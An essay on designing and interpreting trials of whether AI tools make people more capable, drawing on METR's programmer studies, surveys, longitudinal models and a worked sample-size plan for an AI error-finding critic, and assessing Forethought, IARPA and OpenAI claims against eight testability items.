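Adding pupils to the same classes provides little extra information. Nine classes of 25 provide about as much information as 66 independent pupils, and nine classes of 50 only about as much as 76. If a school gives one class an AI tutor and compares it with one other class, the school can't separate the tutor's effect from the teacher's, however many pupils there are.

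Researchers who ignore this will report a margin of error that is too narrow, by nearly half in this example. A reader can check by looking for the number of classes or teams, which matters more than the number of people.

### What people believe about their own results

The clearest evidence that people can misjudge how much AI helps them comes from Becker's trial, which METR ran in early 2025. The 16 programmers had worked on the trial's large, well-established projects for an average of five years. They chose 246 real tasks of about two hours each and earned $150 an hour. When they could use AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude models.

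| | Change in time per task when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The programmers had some skill at estimating time, since their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at about 0.6. They could also report how long a task had taken. The measured result relied on these reports, and it was almost the same when calculated from screen recordings. But they couldn't tell how long a task would have taken without AI, so a questionnaire about what people did can't replace a comparison group.

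The study had only sixteen programmers, and the true slowdown could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 39%. The programmers also knew their projects unusually well and used tools that are now out of date. The measured slowdown is weak evidence about AI today, but the gap between what the programmers believed and what was measured is still a good reason not to rely on testimonials.

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It had 57 programmers, including ten from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI (plausible range 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

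METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Some people worked on something else while AI agents ran, so they had trouble saying how long a task had taken.

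Suppose AI saves 5% of the time on 70 tasks and 50% on another 30 of the same length. The average saving is 18.5%. But if programmers withhold the 30 tasks where AI helps most, the trial will measure a saving of only 5%. METR therefore thinks its figures probably understate the true saving, which seems right, but nobody can calculate by how much.

METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which everyone does the same tasks. It could also assign each programmer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. Programmers then couldn't keep particular tasks out of the trial, but even more of them might refuse to take part, and METR would need more participants.

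Surveys are much cheaper. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI helped them. The median answers were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded. Both can be true because AI makes it easy to produce things of little value, such as a polished chart that nobody would otherwise have made.

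METR got replies from only about 2% of the people it emailed, and those who like AI may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of value. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR was able to examine public work by two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated.

### Approval and continued use

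Developers commonly train chatbots on people's judgments of individual answers. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that this wrongly assumes that what people prefer in the moment will benefit them later. They call this focus on immediate preferences "alignment myopia". For example, a student may prefer a chatbot that finishes her essay, even if she would learn more from one that asks what she is trying to say.

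Companies first designed recommendation systems, which choose what people see on social media and video sites, to get clicks and likes. They later realised that clicks were a poor guide to what users wanted in the long run. Many switched to measuring whether people kept coming back, although people also come back to things that are bad for them.

Continued use of an AI tool does not prove that it raises productivity. After Becker's trial, 69% of the programmers continued to use Cursor, though it had probably slowed them down. They may have had a good reason, since some said that working with AI took less effort.

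Denton and colleagues review existing research and report no new experiment. They cite a year-long study by Ehsan and colleagues in which cancer specialists became more productive early on but gradually lost expertise. This and similar cases show that what users approve of can differ from what benefits them, but not how often this happens. Denton and colleagues also recognise that a developer who overrides users' preferences for their own good may be paternalistic, particularly as people disagree about what a good life is.

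The tax firm can test whether trainees' approval is a useful guide to how much they learn. It could give half its trainees a version of the program that marks errors at once, and the other half a version that first asks for the trainee's own judgment. If trainees rate the first version higher but those who used the second do better without the program, the firm should ignore the ratings. If the version with higher ratings also teaches more, ratings may be an easy way to choose between future versions.

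### Drop-out, novelty and changing models

Dropouts can make a program seem to raise scores when it doesn't. Suppose each group starts with 80 people who score 60 and 20 who score 30, an average of 54. If the program has no effect but its 20 weakest users drop out, its group will average 60 and seem to have gained 6 points. The exclusions in Liu's first experiment could have caused a similar error.

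The firm should try to test everyone it assigned to the program, including those who stopped using it, and report how many left each group and why. A large difference between the groups is a warning sign that drop-out may have affected the result. In Becker's trial, programmers failed to finish seven of the tasks without AI and six with it, so this kind of drop-out probably didn't affect the result much.

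A tool's novelty can raise results because people try harder with it, or lower them because people haven't learned to use it. If the firm tests trainees every month, a gain from novelty should fade, while a gain from learning the tool should grow.

Becker and colleagues checked whether their programmers needed more practice with AI. Leaving out each person's first eight tasks with AI made little difference. The one programmer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience seemed to be about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that experts might benefit. But after publication, a second programmer said they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours. AI had slowed this programmer down, and including both reduced the apparent benefit to about zero.

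A supplier may also replace the model halfway through the trial. Randomisation still makes the comparison fair, because both groups experience the same months, but the result averages the effects of two products. The firm can ask the supplier to keep the old version available. If that is impossible, it should record which model each trainee used and test the new one alone on the same returns. If the trainees' lead jumps from 5 points to 12 in the week of the change and the model's score on its own also jumps, the gain probably comes from the model rather than the trainees.

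### Effects over years, on children and on institutions

Few trials can keep people away from AI for ten years, and METR expects even short trials to become more expensive as working without AI takes relatively more effort. Randomly assigning some children to grow up without a technology their friends use would also be hard to justify. By the time researchers could see how the children reasoned as adults, the AI systems the children had used would be long out of date.

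A trial inside one firm also can't show how other institutions would respond if every firm bought the same program. Tax authorities might look for different errors, and colleges might stop teaching people to check returns by hand. These changes could matter more than the program's effects on the trainees in the trial, but they are hard to test because a country has only one tax system.

Staggered adoption can extend the comparison. If an education authority plans to give 40 schools an AI tutor anyway but can train teachers in only ten schools a year, it can draw lots to decide the order.

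| End of year | First ten schools | Second ten | Third ten | Last ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year of use | none | none | none |
| 2 | 2 years | 1 year | none | none |
| 3 | 3 years | 2 years | 1 year | none |
| 4 | 4 years | 3 years | 2 years | 1 year |

At the end of the third year, the authority can compare schools that have used the tutor for three years with schools that have never had it. After that, every school has it. But pupils who left the last ten schools before the tutor arrived never used it there, so researchers can still compare them with other former pupils many years later. Norway's gradual extension of compulsory schooling allowed a similar comparison of young men's test scores.

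If schools choose when to adopt the tutor, ambitious ones will probably go first. Researchers should then check whether the schools' results were already diverging before any of them adopted it. They should also be careful about using early adopters as the comparison for later ones, because the tutor may still be changing the early schools.

A panel study tests the same people at intervals for years and records how much they use AI. It can show slow changes, but doesn't by itself show what caused them. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, point out that such studies can confuse the effects of ageing with differences between generations and with practice at the test. People who drop out may also differ from those who stay.

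Adding new participants every year helps researchers detect practice effects. If 35-year-olds taking the test for the fifth time do better than 35-year-olds taking it for the first time, practice may be the reason. Because people choose how much to use AI, researchers could also offer a free subscription and training to a randomly chosen half of the panel, then compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't.

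### A mathematical model of the long run

Jolakoski and colleagues also tried to work out what could happen over decades with a mathematical model. It reduces a person's mind to two numbers on an IQ-like scale, one for reasoning about new problems (X) and one for accumulated knowledge (Y). Without AI, they change each year at these rates:

change in X = 8.37 − 0.244X + 0.125Y

change in Y = 2.13 − 0.155Y + 0.161X

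Each ability tends to fade but supports the other, and the two settle at about 88 for reasoning and 105 for knowledge. AI can alter any of the four numbers that multiply X or Y. Its influence follows an S-shaped curve, R⁴/(R⁴ + 1), where R is the AI's ability divided by the person's. Jolakoski and colleagues put R at 0.54 for a recent leading model, which gives AI about 8% of its maximum influence. They also assume that AI reaches its limit before people change much.

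In one set of calculations, AI makes reasoning fade faster but also helps people turn reasoning into knowledge. The outcome depends on how strong the second effect is.

| Maximum increase in how much reasoning adds to knowledge | Change in reasoning | Change in knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | −5.8 | −4.1 |
| 70% | −2.1 | +3.4 |
| 120% | +2.3 | +12.2 |

Nobody has measured these percentages. Jolakoski and colleagues chose a range of values to see what would follow, so the model can't predict whether AI will make people better or worse at thinking. With other values, people's abilities no longer settle at a stable level, or they rise and fall in a cycle of about 31 years. In that cycle, reasoning falls as low as 8.6, about six standard deviations below the average, which is implausible for a typical adult.

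The model also assumes a person's abilities and an AI system's belong on the same scale, and it leaves out differences between people. It is mainly useful for identifying what a panel study should measure, especially whether people who use AI still turn their own reasoning into lasting knowledge. To estimate that, researchers would have to test both abilities in the same people for years while recording how they used AI. Jolakoski and colleagues know of no such record.

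## A complete specification, worked through and applied to real proposals

Suppose a software company asks a foundation to pay for a trial of an AI critic, a program that looks for errors in research reports. In its first proposal, the company claims only that the critic will "make junior analysts sharper". The foundation asks for the eight items that would let a test refute this claim, and the company supplies them.

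| Item | The company's answer |
|---|---|
| Who improves | Analysts in their first two years at research organisations |
| On which tasks | Finding planted errors in research reports on unfamiliar topics |
| With the tool or without it | Without it |
| By what mechanism | An analyst marks the errors she sees, and the critic then asks about passages she passed over. She learns which kinds of error she misses and starts looking for them |
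| Compared with what | Analysts who spend the same hours checking the same reports, then compare notes with a colleague |
| By how much | At least 3 more errors found out of every 100 |
| After how long | 12 weeks of use |
| What counts as failure | A result that rules out a gain of 3 points |

The company claims a retained gain, so it is proposing a form of teaching. The topics must be unfamiliar because analysts who spend 12 weeks on housing reports will learn a lot about housing with or without a critic.

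In the company's earlier tests, junior analysts found 40% of planted errors, so the target is 43%. At that rate, an analyst who checks 50 reports a year, with four serious errors in each, would catch six more errors a year, even with the program off.

Even 3 points may be hard to achieve. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes an experiment in which a journal planted nine major errors in reports of medical trials and sent them to 607 peer reviewers. On average, they found 2.6 of the nine, or 29%. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four trials with 616 reviewers and found that training made no difference to the quality of their reviews, though the estimate was imprecise and the trials' results were inconsistent.

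### Planting the errors

The company can copy the method Paul Litvak used to test AI systems in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026). He planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The AI models caught his first errors straight away, so he made harder ones by deleting things, such as the sentence that explained how a study had calculated its main measure. Seven errors, all omissions, went undetected by every system he tested.

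Litvak did not count false alarms. One model made 704 comments on the ten papers, about 70 per paper, and caught 66 of the planted errors. Some of its other comments may have been right, since the original papers had flaws of their own, but nobody checked. The company has to count false alarms, because an analyst who marked every sentence would find every error. It therefore lets each analyst, and the critic when it works alone, mark at most 15 passages in a report. The test has four reports with ten planted errors in each.

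### How many analysts, and what would settle the question

Analysts' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, so a gain of 3 points is 0.2 standard deviations. By the formula for sample size, the trial needs 392 analysts in each group. If a fifth of the analysts who start drop out, the company has to start with 392 / 0.8 = 490 in each group, or 980 altogether. That drop-out rate is realistic. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, 167 people registered for an online training module and 131 of them (78%) finished it and reviewed a manuscript.

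The assumed standard deviation of 15 points is less certain. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that scores on one report in the peer-review experiment had a standard deviation of 1.9 errors out of nine, or 21 points. At that level, the trial would need nearly 780 analysts in each group. An average over four reports should vary less than a score on one, so 15 points is plausible, but the company should check it in a small pilot before recruiting 980 people.

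With 392 analysts in each group, the measured gain has a margin of error of 1.96 × 15 × √(2/392), or 2.1 points. The foundation uses this margin to write down its verdicts in advance.

| Measured gain | What the plausible range would exclude | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2.1 points | Zero | The critic teaches something |
| 0.9 to 2.1 points | Neither zero nor 3 | Unresolved |
| Less than 0.9 points | A gain of 3 | The proposal has failed |

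The trial has about an 80% chance of ending in failure if the critic teaches nothing, and about the same chance of showing that the critic teaches something if the true gain is 3 points.

### Interpreting a result

Suppose the trial ends with 392 analysts left in each group and these scores:

| Who checked the reports | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Comparison group, without the critic | 40% |
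| Critic's users, with the critic | 66% |
| The critic alone | 60% |
| Critic's users, without the critic | 41% |

The assisted gain is 66 − 40 = 26 points, which is large, but it isn't what the company set out to show.

The joint advantage is 66 − 60 = 6 points. If the analysts and the critic had found errors independently, together they would have found 76%, because the analysts would have missed 60% of the 40% that the critic missed, which is 24% of all errors. The pairs fell 10 points short of that, perhaps because analysts rejected some of the critic's correct findings or stopped looking hard for errors themselves.

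In practice, human and AI reviewers seem to notice different things. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), in which 45 scientists judged reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals, found that the points raised by a human reviewer and an AI reviewer overlapped by only 5.1%, and those raised by two human reviewers by 3.4%. About 82% of the points that only AI reviewers raised were correct. A joint advantage is therefore plausible, but 6 percentage points is only two or three of the 40 errors in this test. To make that figure much more reliable, the company would need more reports, because additional analysts would all be checking the same four.

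A better model could also remove the advantage. If a newer critic found 75% alone and the pairs still found 66%, the joint advantage would be −9 points. Such a jump is realistic. In Litvak's test, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 caught as many as 60 errors in March 2026, and its GPT-5.5 caught as many as 71 in June, 14 weeks later, which is only slightly longer than the company's trial. Newer models don't always do better, though. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 caught slightly fewer errors than Opus 4.6 had. The analysts could still help even if the critic found 75% alone. Working independently, they and the critic could together find 85%, so the company would have a reason to look for a better way of combining their work.

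The retained gain is 41 − 40 = 1 point, with a plausible range from −1.1 to 3.1. The analysts may have learned nothing from the critic, or their gain may have just reached the 3-point target. The result therefore doesn't establish either that the analysts improved or that the critic doesn't work. If the true gain is 1 point, a new trial would need 882 analysts in each group to distinguish it from 3 points, and 3,528 to distinguish it from zero.

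### What a funder, an employer and a teacher should conclude

By the foundation's own rule, the trial it paid for didn't resolve whether the critic teaches. The best estimate of the effect is a third of the target, so the foundation should check whether the mechanism worked before paying for a larger trial. The critic's records show what analysts did when it asked about a passage. If most clicked through to the answer without rereading the passage, the company needs to redesign the critic. If most found the error themselves, and later did better on the kinds of error they used to miss, a trial with 882 analysts in each group could be worth the money.

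An employer mainly wants fewer errors in its published reports. If an analyst has to approve every report anyway, the relevant change is from 40% to 66% of errors caught, and the employer should probably buy the critic. If the employer could let the critic work alone, it has to decide whether catching 6 more errors out of 100 is worth the analysts' time. The trial also makes it unlikely that the critic's users ended up more than about a point less skilled than their colleagues, so the 1-point result that disappointed the foundation is good enough for an employer that only wanted to avoid harm.

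A teacher's students will have to find errors without the critic, so the 66% is irrelevant to her. In the trial, analysts learned about as much from 12 weeks with the critic as from comparing notes with a colleague, which costs nothing. If her students can work in pairs, she has no reason to switch to the critic. If they study alone at home, it may be a reasonable substitute, but she should test it on students first, because they may know less than junior analysts and learn differently.

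### Forethought's rhetoric highlighting

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) includes a tool that resembles the critic. The tool, called rhetoric highlighting, would mark misleading sentences wherever people read or write. It would look for logical fallacies, emotionally loaded language, selective quotation, misused statistics and citations that misrepresent their source. A faint underline would mark a minor problem, and different colours would mark different kinds of manipulation. Readers could hover over a highlight for a one-line explanation, click to see the evidence, or hide a whole category of highlights. Writers could run the same tool on their own drafts.

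Forethought suggests that the program might work in five steps:

1. It splits the text into claims, including those that the text only implies.
2. It fetches the relevant passages from any works the text cites, along with other background.
3. It runs classifiers, programs trained to recognise particular kinds of rhetorical problem.
4. It estimates how serious each possible problem is.
5. It decides which problems to show, so that readers don't see trivial or repetitive warnings.

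Forethought also estimates the cost. Someone who reads 30 pages an hour, with 20 sentences on each page, reads 600 sentences an hour. If the program calls a language model five times per sentence, using 1,000 tokens (the fragments of words that models process) each time, an hour of reading takes 3 million tokens. At late-2025 prices, that would cost at least $1 and perhaps hundreds of dollars. Few people would pay this for everything they read, but readers of the same text can share the cost. If 10,000 people read a report that cost $100 to check, each reader's share would be one cent.

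The first users might therefore be people who evaluate important documents, such as peer reviewers, legislative staff and journalists. The first product could be a cite-checker, a button that shows a claim beside the passage it cites so the reader can see whether the source supports it.

An engineer could start building from this description, which makes it much more useful than a promise to "improve public debate". But it doesn't specify how readers' judgment should change. Better flags may not lead to better judgment, because a claim's tone doesn't determine whether it's true. Readers might reject true claims because the program has marked their tone, or trust false ones because it hasn't.

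Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), which introduces the series, describes the tools as "just early sketches", meant to help people imagine such technology and to encourage others to build it. The sketch of rhetoric highlighting does both, so it would be unfair to treat it as a failed research plan because of these gaps. They become a problem only when someone asks for money to release the tool based on its expected benefits.

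Some of Forethought's other sketches are closer to having a measure or a comparison. *Design sketches* (2026) on strategic awareness includes an automatic forecasting tool, and notes that forecasts are easy to score once the outcome is known. Scoring them would measure the tool's accuracy, but not whether its users made better decisions. *Design Sketches* (2026) on personal decision-making concedes that specialised tools may be no better than ordinary chatbots, so anyone testing one of the sketches should compare it with a chatbot.

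### A statement from OpenAI

Developers make much broader claims. In *Our principles*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, writes that AI "will give people more capability and agency" (Altman, 2026). He later comes closer to a measurable claim about assisted performance when he says that users should reliably be able to accomplish "increasingly valuable tasks with our services". He also says that AI can help everyone "learn more", which would require a retained gain.

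A statement of principles doesn't have to include a test, and the figures OpenAI publishes about its users don't provide one. *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026) reports that people on individual ChatGPT plans sent about 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than in their first month, and had tried about twice as many kinds of task. The figures can't show whether people send more messages because ChatGPT helps them do more or because they have stopped doing things for themselves.

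In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg suggests that people's capabilities may grow at least as fast as automation, and cites "recent statistics" without naming them. To check this, someone would first have to find a scale that measures both human capabilities and automation.

*Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) gives examples that OpenAI could test, such as helping someone with a medical bill. OpenAI could recruit patients who think a hospital has overcharged them, offer a randomly chosen half a free subscription, and compare how much of the disputed amount each group gets cancelled. With more than a billion weekly users, OpenAI would have little trouble finding volunteers.

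### The eight items applied

The table also includes *REASON*, a programme from IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. It is more developed than a sketch but not yet a product. *REASON* describes a tool for American intelligence analysts that would work like a grammar checker for evidence and reasoning. While an analyst drafted a report, the tool would suggest evidence she had overlooked and point out weaknesses in her argument. IARPA invited proposals in 2023 and planned to have an independent team evaluate the results.

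| Item | Rhetoric highlighting | REASON | Altman's statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who improves | Readers and writers, perhaps starting with reviewers, policy staff and journalists | Intelligence analysts | People in general |
| On which tasks | Noticing misleading sentences and misrepresented sources | Writing reports with better evidence and reasoning | "Increasingly valuable tasks" |
| With the tool or without it | With it, though a version for classrooms implies learning | With it | With it, though "learn more" implies learning |
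| By what mechanism | Highlights with short explanations and sources | Suggestions while the analyst writes | Access to powerful AI |
| Compared with what | Missing | Missing | Steam engines and electricity, but not people without AI |
| By how much | Missing | "Substantially" | Far more than those technologies |
| After how long | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| What counts as failure | Missing | An independent evaluation, but no threshold | Missing |
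| Smallest addition that would make it testable | In one sitting, readers with the tool spot at least 10 more misrepresented citations out of 100 than readers with a chatbot, and wrongly reject no more than 3 extra accurate ones | After three months, experts who don't know who had the tool prefer its users' reports to those of analysts with a search engine at least 60% of the time | Within six months, patients offered ChatGPT get at least 10 percentage points more of a disputed hospital bill cancelled than patients with only the hospital's helpline |

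The numbers in the last row are examples, and the proposers may have good reasons to choose others. IARPA's entry comes from a short public summary, which wouldn't normally include a full test plan. Altman's statement needs the biggest change, because it has to be narrowed to a claim about particular people and a particular task. If the patients did get more of their bills cancelled, that would support only the claim about patients. OpenAI would need many such results before it could say much about people in general.

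### A first result for an exploratory sketch

Rhetoric highlighting doesn't need a trial with hundreds of people yet. A builder could start with the cite-checker, because it is easier to tell whether a source supports a claim than whether a sentence is manipulative. Engelbart chose programmers for a similar reason, since it is easy to tell whether a program works.

The builder could take 200 citations from published reports and ask two experts to check each one against its source. Suppose they agree that 40 misrepresent their sources. The builder then tries two versions of the cite-checker.

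| | Cautious version | Eager version |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresented citations flagged, out of 40 | 28 | 36 |
| Accurate citations flagged, out of 160 | 7 | 84 |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 30% |

The eager version catches more misrepresentations, but 70% of its warnings are wrong, so readers would soon learn to ignore it. These accuracy results should be the first used to decide whether the project continues. If no version can find at least half of the misrepresented citations while keeping three-quarters of its warnings correct, the builder should stop or try a different method before involving any readers.

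If a version passes, the next step could follow a pilot study planned in *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026). Fifty students review a paper alone and submit judgments they can't change later. Some then get AI feedback, while the others continue unaided for the same amount of time. The study would test whether the feedback helps students find more major problems without leading them to raise more false ones. In a test of the cite-checker, the second group should have an ordinary chatbot instead of working unaided.

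With 25 people in each group, such a pilot would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference were at least 0.8 standard deviations, or 12 points in the analysts' test. The pilot would therefore be large enough to detect an assisted gain like the critic's 26 points, but too small to reliably detect a retained gain of 3 points. If readers with the cite-checker do no better than readers with a chatbot, or also become suspicious of accurate citations, the builder has little reason to pay for a larger trial of the same version.

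Other sketches need different first results. Forethought also proposes a program that warns people before they send an angry email, to help them act in ways they will later endorse. A builder could have the program withhold half of its warnings at random, then ask users a week later which emails they regret, counting every email that met the program's criteria for a warning. If people regret as many of the emails with warnings as without them, the warnings interrupt people without helping them.
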